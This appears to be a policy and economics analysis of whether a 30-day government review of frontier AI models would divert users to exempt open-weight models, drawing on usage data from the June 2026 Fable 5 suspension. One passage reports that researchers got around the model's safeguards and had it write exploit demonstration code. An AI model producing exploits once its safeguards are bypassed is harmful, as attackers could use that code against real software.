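The method also shows only past progress. The best open model in June had caught up with closed models from the previous November and February, but the method cannot show when an open model will catch up with the closed models of June. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI cautions that open models may not repeat them on the same schedule. At a constant lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model would have matched them between August and November 2026. AISI planned to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, after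 its developer released the weights, which the developer had said it would do at the end of July.

The results cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities. The lag could be quite different in biology, or in the office work and programming that most companies want a model for.

### Setting the delay against the lag

If open and closed models improve at a steady pace, a 30-day wait takes about one month off a closed model's lead. A lead of four to seven months shrinks to three to six by the time the public can use the model, a loss of 14 to 25%. When the lead was six to ten months, the same wait would have taken off 10 to 17%.

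During the wait, however, the exempt system has to compete with the developer's previous model, not with the one under review. Suppose the previous model is a months old when its successor is ready, review adds a wait of w months, and exempt systems trail by L months. An exempt system overtakes the previous model during the wait, or has already overtaken it, only if:

a + w > L

With a two-month-old predecessor and a one-month review, a + w is 3, so the predecessor stays ahead even at the short end of AISI's range. Other combinations give different results:

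| Previous model's age at start (months) | Wait (months) | If exempt systems trail by 4 months | If they trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Previous model stays ahead | Previous model stays ahead |
| 2 | 3 | Exempt system leads in the last month | Previous model stays ahead |
| 5 | 1 | Exempt system leads throughout | Previous model stays ahead |

GPT-5.6 resembles the first row. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, was less than three months old when the wait for GPT-5.6 ended, since SecureBio was still testing pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on 9 April. The best open model that AISI had tested by then was at best comparable to closed models from February. Someone who wanted help with security work, could not get GPT-5.6 and cared mainly about quality would therefore have done better to stay with GPT-5.5 than to download GLM-5.2.

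The exempt systems are much cheaper. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. This gap exists with or without review, so review affects what customers pay only if it holds back a cheaper closed model. This happened in June, when the restriction covered Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. For two weeks most customers had to pay twice as much for similar performance. A few may have tried an open model as a result, although Terra would still have cost far more than DeepSeek.

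Open models also have the lasting advantage of giving customers control, whereas the previous closed model is a fallback only while its developer keeps it available. In August OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT but kept it in its API, according to OpenAI's release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026). Fear of a sudden withdrawal makes control more valuable to a customer, but a short wait for a new model does not.

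### When a short delay could still divert users

Delays from repeated reviews don't necessarily add up. If a developer keeps working on its next model while the government reviews the current one, each release arrives a month late, and the developer's lead over exempt developers stays one month shorter than it would have been. The delays accumulate if review also slows development, for example because limits on employees' use of a model keep them from using it to build its successor. Each new model then falls further behind schedule, and the lead shrinks with every cycle. Customers who have waited several times may also start keeping an exempt model ready in case of delays.

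A shrinking lag more directly weakens the argument that users can fall back on a model's predecessor during review. If exempt systems trailed by only two months, they would match a two-month-old predecessor on the first day of the wait. If they trailed by less than a month, they would match the reviewed model before a 30-day review ended. The lag also changes in jumps, because open models arrive in clusters. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released open-weight models within roughly three weeks in April 2026. A cluster like that could turn a large lead into a narrow one during a review.

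Fast release cycles make the fallback model newer and so harder for an exempt system to beat, but a wait of fixed length also takes up more of each model's useful life. In the earlier example, where 40% of use moved for a month and then returned, the diversion share was about 3% over 12 months. OpenAI documented the successor to GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, and the same wait would give a share of 16% over a life that short. The 40% is only illustrative, and the true figure could be much lower with a fallback just two or three months old.

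## What users did when a model was withdrawn

Anyone estimating the diversion share for a review has to work from similar events. The closest is the 19 days in June 2026 when nobody outside Anthropic could use Claude Fable 5. The suspension was a natural experiment that allowed a comparison between developers who lost the model and developers who had never used it. Most of the work that can be traced went to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, but people who left Anthropic altogether are much harder to find in the data.

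### From launch to return

Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments by which developers bill text). Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June. After that, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), Anthropic planned to charge for it separately until it had enough computing capacity. Many users would therefore have lost their included access two weeks after launch even if the government had done nothing.

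Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also said that customers could still use all its other models.

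Accounts of the reason for the directive differ in emphasis. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

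Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If these results are right, attackers could get most of what the withdrawal denied them from an exempt system. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its comparison covered only the flaws in the Amazon report, so it did not test what else a better bypass might have unlocked.

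Senior Anthropic staff began negotiating at the Commerce Department on 15 June. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). The letter did not address Fable 5, the version the public had been using, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, the German broadcaster DW reported.

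Fable 5 returned on 1 July in a more restricted form. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and then had to buy credits.

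### Developers who lost Fable 5

Hua studied the suspension using public records on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to a project's code in "pull requests". Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua found 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 in the surrounding weeks but never Fable 5.

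In those three days, 82.3% of the 297 developers' Claude-labelled pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. From 2 to 15 July, 26.9% named Fable 5.

Hua then asked whether losing the model made the developers' work less successful, measured by whether someone merged the pull request (accepted it into the project) within seven days. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a holiday or a GitHub outage would affect everyone. Hua therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among Fable 5 users with the change in the control group over the same dates:

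Y_it = α_i + γ_t + β0 × P0 + β1 × P1 + β3 × P3 + ε_it

Y_it is 1 if someone merged developer i's pull request from day t within a week, and 0 otherwise. α_i removes lasting differences between developers, γ_t removes anything that affected all of them on a given day, and ε_it is the remaining error. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the launch, the three launch days and the two weeks after the return. The suspension is the baseline, so each β is the difference between one of those periods and the suspension.

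The estimated effect of having Fable 5, the average of β1 and β3, was 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with no effect. As a check on the method, β0 compares two periods when nobody had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (interval −6.2 to +1.1).

These figures measure the effect of having access to the model, which developers did not use for everything. Adjusting for that gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, but the interval extends to +8.0, so a useful improvement is still possible. Developers also did not slow down during the suspension. Counting all pull requests, labelled or not, each developer opened an average of 4.8 a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

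Merging is a weak test of quality. More than 90% of the group's pull requests were successful in every period, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 that Hua examined more closely, 95% had been merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mainly shows that the developer was satisfied. That is still relevant to displacement, because a developer who is satisfied with Opus 4.8 has little reason to set up an exempt model.

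Fable 5 had scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming problems from real projects. Hua suspects that the gain did not show up in everyday work because developers mostly give models tasks that the older one can already do. A security team that needed Fable 5 for its hardest problems could have lost much more, and little of its work would appear in public pull requests.

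### What the Claude labels miss

These percentages cover only pull requests with a Claude label. They exclude work done with OpenAI's Codex or a Chinese model, so they don't show how many developers left Fable 5 for a rival's tool. Three quarters of the labelled work went to Opus 4.8, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of the developers stayed with Anthropic.

Of the 297 developers, 253 opened pull requests during the suspension, but only 84 opened one with a Claude label. The other 169 might have used Claude without the label, used another company's tool or written the code themselves. Labelled pull requests made up 6.7% of the group's total in that period, and those naming Opus 4.8 made up about 5% of the total.

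Developers who stopped labelling their pull requests may still have been using Claude. Hua separately checked merged pull requests that certainly involved Claude and found that only 1% named the model in the description, which is where the study looked. The study also selected developers because they had labelled a pull request during the three launch days, so some decline afterwards was almost inevitable. Claude-labelled work rose from 6.7% of the group's pull requests before the launch to 16.5% during those days, then fell back to 6.7%. If many of these developers had abandoned Claude because of the suspension, the share would probably have fallen below its old level. This is only modest evidence against a mass departure, because labelling habits could have changed at the same time.

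The weak recovery in July is also partly an artefact of labelling. Of the group's Claude-labelled pull requests in that period, 33.7% named no model, mostly because of one developer's custom footer. Among those that did name a model, Fable 5's share works out at about 41%. There were also other reasons for use to stay low. Subscribers' use was capped for the first six days of Hua's two-week window, and the switch to credits applied for the rest. Anthropic had released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, and the Fourth of July holiday fell within the first week.

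Price seems to have mattered more than lingering distrust. A month after Fable 5's return, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, which uses data from the business-payments company Ramp. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Sol had also just been through a government-restricted launch, so official restrictions evidently do not stop customers from adopting a model once they can get it. Analysts and investors interviewed for Hammond's (2026) *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* likewise ranked political uncertainty below price and performance.

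Hammond's article also says that data-retention rules discouraged some customers, and attributes those rules to the Trump administration. Anthropic's June statement describes a 30-day retention requirement as the company's own, adopted to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Either way, a customer that cannot let a vendor keep its data has a reason to prefer a downloaded model even if it faces no wait for the vendor's model.

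### Traffic on OpenRouter

Tracking moves between vendors requires data from a service that sells several vendors' models, such as the gateway OpenRouter. Software developers connect to OpenRouter once and can then send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post on the suspension, used OpenRouter's daily figures to calculate each vendor's share of input tokens. The table regroups its results.

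| Share of OpenRouter input tokens, June 2026 | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| GLM (made by Z.ai, China) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent (China) | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Vendors not listed | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

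After the launch week, Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points and GLM's rose by 6.7. Shares alone cannot show whether GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, as the post concludes, because other vendors lost share too. MiniMax, another Chinese company, fell by 4.3 points over the same fortnight, and the combined share of the five Chinese vendors went from 67.6% to 65.8%. Much of GLM's growth could therefore have come from people who were already using other exempt models, which would not be displacement. Exempt use could also have risen among the vendors missing from the table, whose share grew from almost nothing to 4.8%. Even if all of that traffic were exempt, the total exempt share would have risen by only about three points.

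The zeros for GLM are also wrong, apparently because the weekly table counts only the new GLM-5.2. According to the post's daily figures, an older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the platform's 24 trillion a week. GLM-5.2 handled roughly 300 billion a day in the last week, or 6.6% of the total. With both models included, GLM's share grew from just under 2% to about 7%, a gain of a little over five points.

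The timing suggests that GLM-5.2's release was the main cause of the rise in GLM traffic. On 13, 14 and 15 June, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet been released. GLM's traffic on those days was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual level. It rose to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced the new model, and to 600 billion on 17 June, when the company published the weights. Two of the first three days fell on a weekend, so only Monday 15 June is a fair comparison. People who urgently needed a replacement for Fable 5 could have switched to GLM-5.1 that Monday, but there is no sign that they did. The suspension may have led more people to try GLM-5.2 when it arrived, but the traffic figures don't show how much of the rise was due to that rather than to the ordinary appeal of a cheap new model.

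Anthropic's traffic fell about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the launch week to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Its share fell more because the platform as a whole grew. Late in the suspension, Anthropic was still handling about a fifth more traffic than before Fable 5 came out, when it handled roughly 4.6 trillion tokens a week.

These shares might look much the same whether almost none or all of OpenRouter's Fable 5 users switched to Chinese models. On a second gateway, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 in its first four days, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). If the same ratio held for tokens on OpenRouter, and the two models made up all of Anthropic's traffic there, Fable 5 would have had about 18% of Anthropic's tokens, or less than 4% of the platform's. Moving all of that traffic to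 a Chinese model would have changed the totals less than GLM-5.2's release did.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, so its data probably overstate how readily the average business would switch models. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) ranks models by tokens processed for developers using its programming interface, which leaves out people who use Claude through Anthropic's own website or apps. Someone with an OpenRouter account can replace Claude with GLM by changing a model name, but switching is harder for a bank with a contract, a security review and staff trained on one product.

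### Where businesses spent their money

Spending records, which cover more ordinary customers, mostly show little sign of companies leaving Anthropic. Ramp found that 42.4% of American businesses paid the company in June, up 1.4 percentage points from May. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) treats paying a platform that hosts many models as the best available proxy for using open or Chinese models. Only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI paid such a platform, and 93.2% of those also used Anthropic. These businesses seem to have been adding models more than replacing them.

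But Ramp counts a business as an Anthropic customer if it pays Anthropic anything. A company that kept its Claude subscription but sent half its programming work to GLM would look the same in Ramp's data as one that changed nothing.

Vercel measures spending and tokens, though its June figures include eleven days before the suspension. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about the same as in April. Open-weight models processed 29% of tokens and accounted for less than 4% of spending, but their growth had begun well before Fable 5's launch. GLM-5.2 was the eleventh most used model by the last week of June, and its customer count grew much faster than its token count. That pattern fits companies trying a new model on small jobs better than companies moving their main workload to it.

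Companies that left Anthropic in June, or hedged against losing it, may instead have gone to another American closed developer and then come back. Slash, a business-banking company, tracked its customers' card payments to AI platforms in *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026). Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9% to 30.0%. The share of all other vendors combined stayed at 2 to 3%.

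In *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026), Slash also found that 23% of software companies and startups with significant spending on either developer were using both, up from 9% in May. The figure fell to about 15% by July.

The Slash data are noisy, however. Its index of total AI spending was 782 in May, 474 in June and 990 in July, partly because a few large bills can move it. OpenAI had gained about 31 points in the 30 days to 24 June compared with the spring, but more than half of those days came before the suspension. Card payments are also a poor guide to the use of open models, since a company can run them on its own hardware or buy heavy use of them cheaply.

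Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restrictions on Fable 5, and then rebounded. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In an earlier government intervention, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected to how the company collected personal information and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT across Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

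*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used a difference-in-differences design, as Hua did, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were bypassing the ban. They estimated what would have happened without it using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match Italy's behaviour before the ban. Google searches and use of Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, both indicated a significant rise in the use of bypassing tools. They suggest that the effort of finding these tools caused the brief drop in output.

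Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and found more mixed effects. Less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Hua notes that experienced developers' overall output did not change. The initial fall of one half should therefore not be taken as a general estimate of the effect of losing an AI model.

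The Italian case is better evidence of attachment to a product than of displacement. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT only in Italy, so Italians could keep using it by connecting through another country. That would not have worked in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 worldwide. Users also can't reach an unreleased model by disguising their location unless the developer has already launched it elsewhere. But if a review delayed a model in only one country, the Italian evidence suggests that some users there would find a way to use the reviewed model before turning to an exempt one.

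### From a withdrawal to a wait

A review before release should cause less immediate switching than a withdrawal of the same length, because people waiting for a new model can keep using the one they have, whereas Fable 5's users had to choose another model the evening Anthropic disabled it. But they had only had Fable 5 for three days, so few had built much around it. Forrester, a research firm that *Quantitative Analysis* cites, thought Anthropic's direct losses would be limited for that reason. Withdrawing a model after a year of use could push far more people away, because they would have to replace working systems.

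The fallback in June was also unusually good. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, 15 days before the 19-day suspension began. If open-weight models trailed by at least four months in programming, as they did in hacking, no exempt system was close to matching Opus 4.8 during the suspension. Developers could also switch to it without changing tools or accounts. A new company with no previous model would have no fallback to offer its waiting customers.

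Fear of losing access applies less directly to pre-deployment review, since a routine review does not take away a model customers already use. But if a review ended with officials blocking a finished model, that might affect customers' plans much as the Fable 5 suspension did.

The diversion share for ordinary programming is probably small during a short review if the developer keeps selling a recent model. The June data are not enough to estimate it, and they are even less informative about the people whose displacement would matter most. A criminal who downloaded GLM-5.2 to replace Fable 5 would have left no Claude label on GitHub and might never have sent a request through a commercial gateway.

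## How readily users switch models, and why

On the model gateway OpenRouter, Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026, more than three months before the American review order. Any estimate of displacement has to subtract that trend and account for the reasons most other users don't switch, even when a much cheaper model is available.

### The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter

Chinese open-weight models made up 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, according to *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z of 100 trillion tokens. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the share of tokens going to open-weight models from all countries rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall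 to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, which one programming tool offered free.

Chinese models first passed American ones on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 February 2026, with 4.12 trillion tokens against 2.94 trillion, according to *China's AI usage surpasses the United States for the first time* (2026). Soon afterwards, press reports put the Chinese share at 61%. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) describes this as a share of total consumption, but by the article's own numbers it covers only the ten most used models, where Chinese models accounted for 5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion tokens. OpenRouter as a whole handled about 12.1 trillion tokens a week, so the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44% of all traffic. The full Chinese share was somewhat higher, since this leaves out Chinese models below the top ten.

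Free offers also inflated the February figure. The programming tool Kilo Code gave away MiniMax M2.5 for a week from 12 February, and a rival tool, Cline, made a similar offer. The model's traffic nearly tripled in a week to 2.45 trillion tokens. By the end of the month it had fallen to about 1.7 trillion, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

The trend continued without the free offers. In the first week of June, before the Fable 5 suspension, four Chinese vendors handled about two thirds of OpenRouter's input tokens. In August, *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) put Chinese models at more than 60% of traffic. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but they show no sign of a jump after the review order. Downloads outside OpenRouter rose similarly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models passed American ones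 in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026.

Use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories was still growing in absolute terms in July 2026, although their share of OpenRouter's traffic had fallen to 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The falling share therefore does not mean that customers were leaving. Much of the growth in use of Chinese models could have come from work that nobody had previously given to an American model.

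### Tokens, spending and users

Because open models are so cheap, they have a much larger share of tokens than of spending. Between May and September 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If open models handled 60% of tokens at those prices, they would receive only about 16% of the money:

(0.6 × 0.23) / (0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 1.86) = 0.16

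Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese models gained share from March 2026.

Token counts also give great weight to a few heavy users. A programming agent that rereads a large codebase at every step can use more tokens in an afternoon than an office worker does in a year. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that requests in which a model calls an outside tool grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. The amount of text in a token also varies, because each model splits text in its own way. In one experiment, a Qwen model needed 1.38 times as many tokens as a DeepSeek model for the same text.

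None of these measures exactly matches the diversion share, d, which should weight each use by the harm it could do. Token counts give too much weight to a harmless rewrite of an old program, which takes millions of tokens, and too little to a convincing phishing email, which may take an attacker only a few. Spending gives almost no weight to someone who moves to a free or very cheap model.

### What happens when a new model arrives

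A review delays a launch, and past launches suggest which models the new model's users would have used in the meantime. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily token counts for 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and looked at three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not visibly change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without an obvious fall in use of any competitor, which suggests that they mostly attracted new use.

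Demirer and colleagues added more launches and found the same two patterns. The fall in use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched the rise in use of Claude 3.7, and Claude 4 Sonnet later took most of its early use from Claude 3.7. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week, but use of the other leading models stayed on trend. If a review had delayed Claude 3.7 by a month, most of its would-be users would probably have kept using Claude 3.5. The new users of Gemini 2.0 Flash are harder to predict. Faced with a delay, they might have waited, gone without AI or picked another cheap model, and several of the cheap models were open-weight.

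Over a longer period, rival developers seem to matter much more. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the token share it lost in its first year. The developer's own newer models took 10 to 14%, or about a third after accounting for customers' attachment to a developer.

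This is consistent with the launch studies. Zhang and colleagues measure shares of a market whose revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year. Among models still on sale after a year, the median model's own revenue fell by only 8%. Rivals gained most of the share largely by winning most of the new business, so few existing customers needed to leave. Customers also move gradually. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual response to a change in the available models takes five and a half weeks, which is longer than a 30-day review.

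How quickly users switch models depends on the work. A frontier model's share of programming tokens halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play tokens in about seven months, while its share of translation tokens did not fall. Programmers seem to care most about having the most capable model, so a delay would frustrate them more than it would a translation company. Security work is not a separate category in the data, but it probably resembles programming.

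### Price gaps and the response to price

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. MiniMax M2.5 cost $0.30 and $1.10, and scored only 0.6 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that open ones were about 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark score.

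Many customers still chose closed models despite their higher price. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech found that closed models handled nearly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, according to MIT Sloan, although open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release. They estimated that moving work to open models would have saved the world economy roughly $25 billion a year. Some of that extra spending may have been justified, because benchmarks may miss qualities that customers value.

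Whether a review would displace customers depends partly on why they have stayed with closed models. Customers who pay more because a closed model is better have less reason to stay if a review delays the next improvement, but those whose company's software depends on Claude will still depend on it during the review. Closed models could hold a high share at high prices for either reason. Since OpenRouter's customers have moved towards cheap models in 2026, those still paying for closed ones are presumably the customers who most want or need them.

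Two estimates suggest that demand responds only moderately to price. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model at different prices, using 32,539 daily observations and controlling for lasting differences between hosts and for anything that affected a model on a given day. A 10% higher price was associated with about 11% fewer tokens. Switching between different models should be less sensitive to price, because these hosts offer an identical model and some of the response reflects OpenRouter's automatic routing. Zhang and colleagues compared different models and found a fall of about 7% for the same price difference, but that figure is too low if costlier models have advantages that the study could not measure.

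On these estimates, if review raised a closed model's price by 5%, its use would fall by roughly 3.5 to 5.5%, and only part of that use would move to exempt systems. A delay could matter more. In the demand model of Zhang and colleagues, a capability advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share by about fifteen, so the quality of the fallback model matters more than any plausible compliance cost.

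### What holds users in place and what frees them

Replacing a model can break the software around it. *Model Deprecation Is a Systems Migration* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a team that changes the model's name in its code, runs a quick test and releases the result. Three weeks later, the new model is giving unrequested diagnoses and using five times as many tokens, and the company's software can't read its answers because the format has changed. Teams can avoid these problems by first testing the new model on their own tasks, but this takes time.

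The same trouble can arise when a vendor retires an old model, since the customer must then test a replacement anyway and might as well consider an exempt one. Retirements should seldom coincide with a review, though. Zhang and colleagues found that developers keep a model available for a median of 16 months, usually until well after releasing its successor.

Stored conversations are a smaller obstacle to switching. Providers keep a processed copy of a long conversation, called a cache, and charge much less to reuse it than to process the text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model that had cached histories of up to 200,000 tokens with a Qwen model that received the same histories without a cache. At 100,000 tokens, Qwen's ordinary input price was about 20 times DeepSeek's cached price. But when neither model had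 a cache, Qwen was about 44% cheaper. The customer pays the higher price when first moving a conversation, so it might deter someone in the middle of a long task but probably not a company planning for the next year.

Large companies probably switch less readily because of contracts and trust. Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may avoid open models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or limited support. In the company records they examined from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, more than half of the companies used a single model in a typical month, and most of the others put over 90% of their use into one. On OpenRouter, by contrast, Borri and colleagues found that 70% of accounts used models from at least two providers.

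*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT subscribers what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI. The 20% is only 14 people answering a hypothetical question, and many of them might have chosen another closed chatbot.

Shared interfaces make switching much easier. OpenRouter's customers can name a fallback model for when their first choice is unavailable. They also don't need their own hardware to use open models. By December 2025 OpenRouter had listed 90 companies that run models for others, and each of the 14 most widely hosted open models was available from at least ten of them. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* (2026) advised engineers to keep their tools, prompts and routing separate from any one model. Following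 this advice makes it easier for a company to leave a closed model but also to return to it, so the developer is less likely to lose that customer permanently because of a temporary delay.

Even so, MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users after better ones appear, even on OpenRouter. Customers can easily change a model's name in the code, but they then have the harder job of checking that everything still works.

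### Estimating the diversion share

Economists use a "diversion ratio" to describe how much of one product's lost demand goes to another. An analyst could predict it from a demand model before any review takes place. In the simplest such model, the logit, users who cannot have a product spread across the others in proportion to their popularity:

diversion to exempt systems = s_E / (1 − s_i)

Here s_i and s_E are the market shares that the reviewed model and exempt systems would have had without the review. Suppose the new model would have 10% of the market, the developer's previous model 10%, other reviewed models 20% and exempt systems 60%. The logit then predicts that 60/90, or 67%, of the use the new model would have had goes to exempt systems.

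That ignores customers' attachment to a developer, which the Claude launches suggest can be strong. A nested logit adds a number between 0 and 1, σ, which is higher when customers treat one developer's models as closer substitutes for each other. Zhang and colleagues estimate σ at 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.39. The table shows the results of their formula for the example. The last row uses an arbitrary higher σ to represent launches like Claude 3.7's, where nearly all the early use came from the same developer's other models.

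| Attachment to a developer (σ) | To the developer's previous model | To other reviewed models | To exempt systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple logit) | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| 0.21 | 26% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 5% | 16% |

With the same market shares, the prediction ranges from 16% to 67%, depending on an assumption that the data only partly settle. It also depends on the shares themselves. If exempt systems had 20% of the market instead of 60%, with the difference going to other reviewed models, the simple logit would predict 22%. These are long-run figures. At the speed Zhang and colleagues estimate, only about two fifths of the eventual switching would happen in the first four weeks.

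Measuring diversion from an actual review would be more convincing. Ideally, as Demirer and colleagues say of model launches, researchers would give some users access at random and withhold it from others. Without such an experiment, an analyst could use a difference-in-differences design, as Hua did for Fable 5, and compare early adopters, who took up the developer's previous models within days, with similar customers who usually wait several months. The review withholds something that early adopters would have used immediately, but it changes little for the second group in the short run. If E is a group's use of exempt systems per user, and N is the use that early adopters would have made of the new model, then:

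d = (change in E for early adopters − change in E for the comparison group) / N

Suppose early adopters increase their use of exempt systems from 30 tasks a week to 38 during the review, while the comparison group goes from 30 to 35. Judging from earlier launches, the early adopters would have given the new model 40 tasks a week. Their use of exempt systems rose by 3 tasks more than the comparison group's, so d is 3/40, or 7.5%. An analyst who looked only at early adopters would attribute all 8 extra tasks to the review and put d at 20%.

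The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the review, so the analyst should check whether both groups' use of exempt systems was growing at the same rate in the months before the review.

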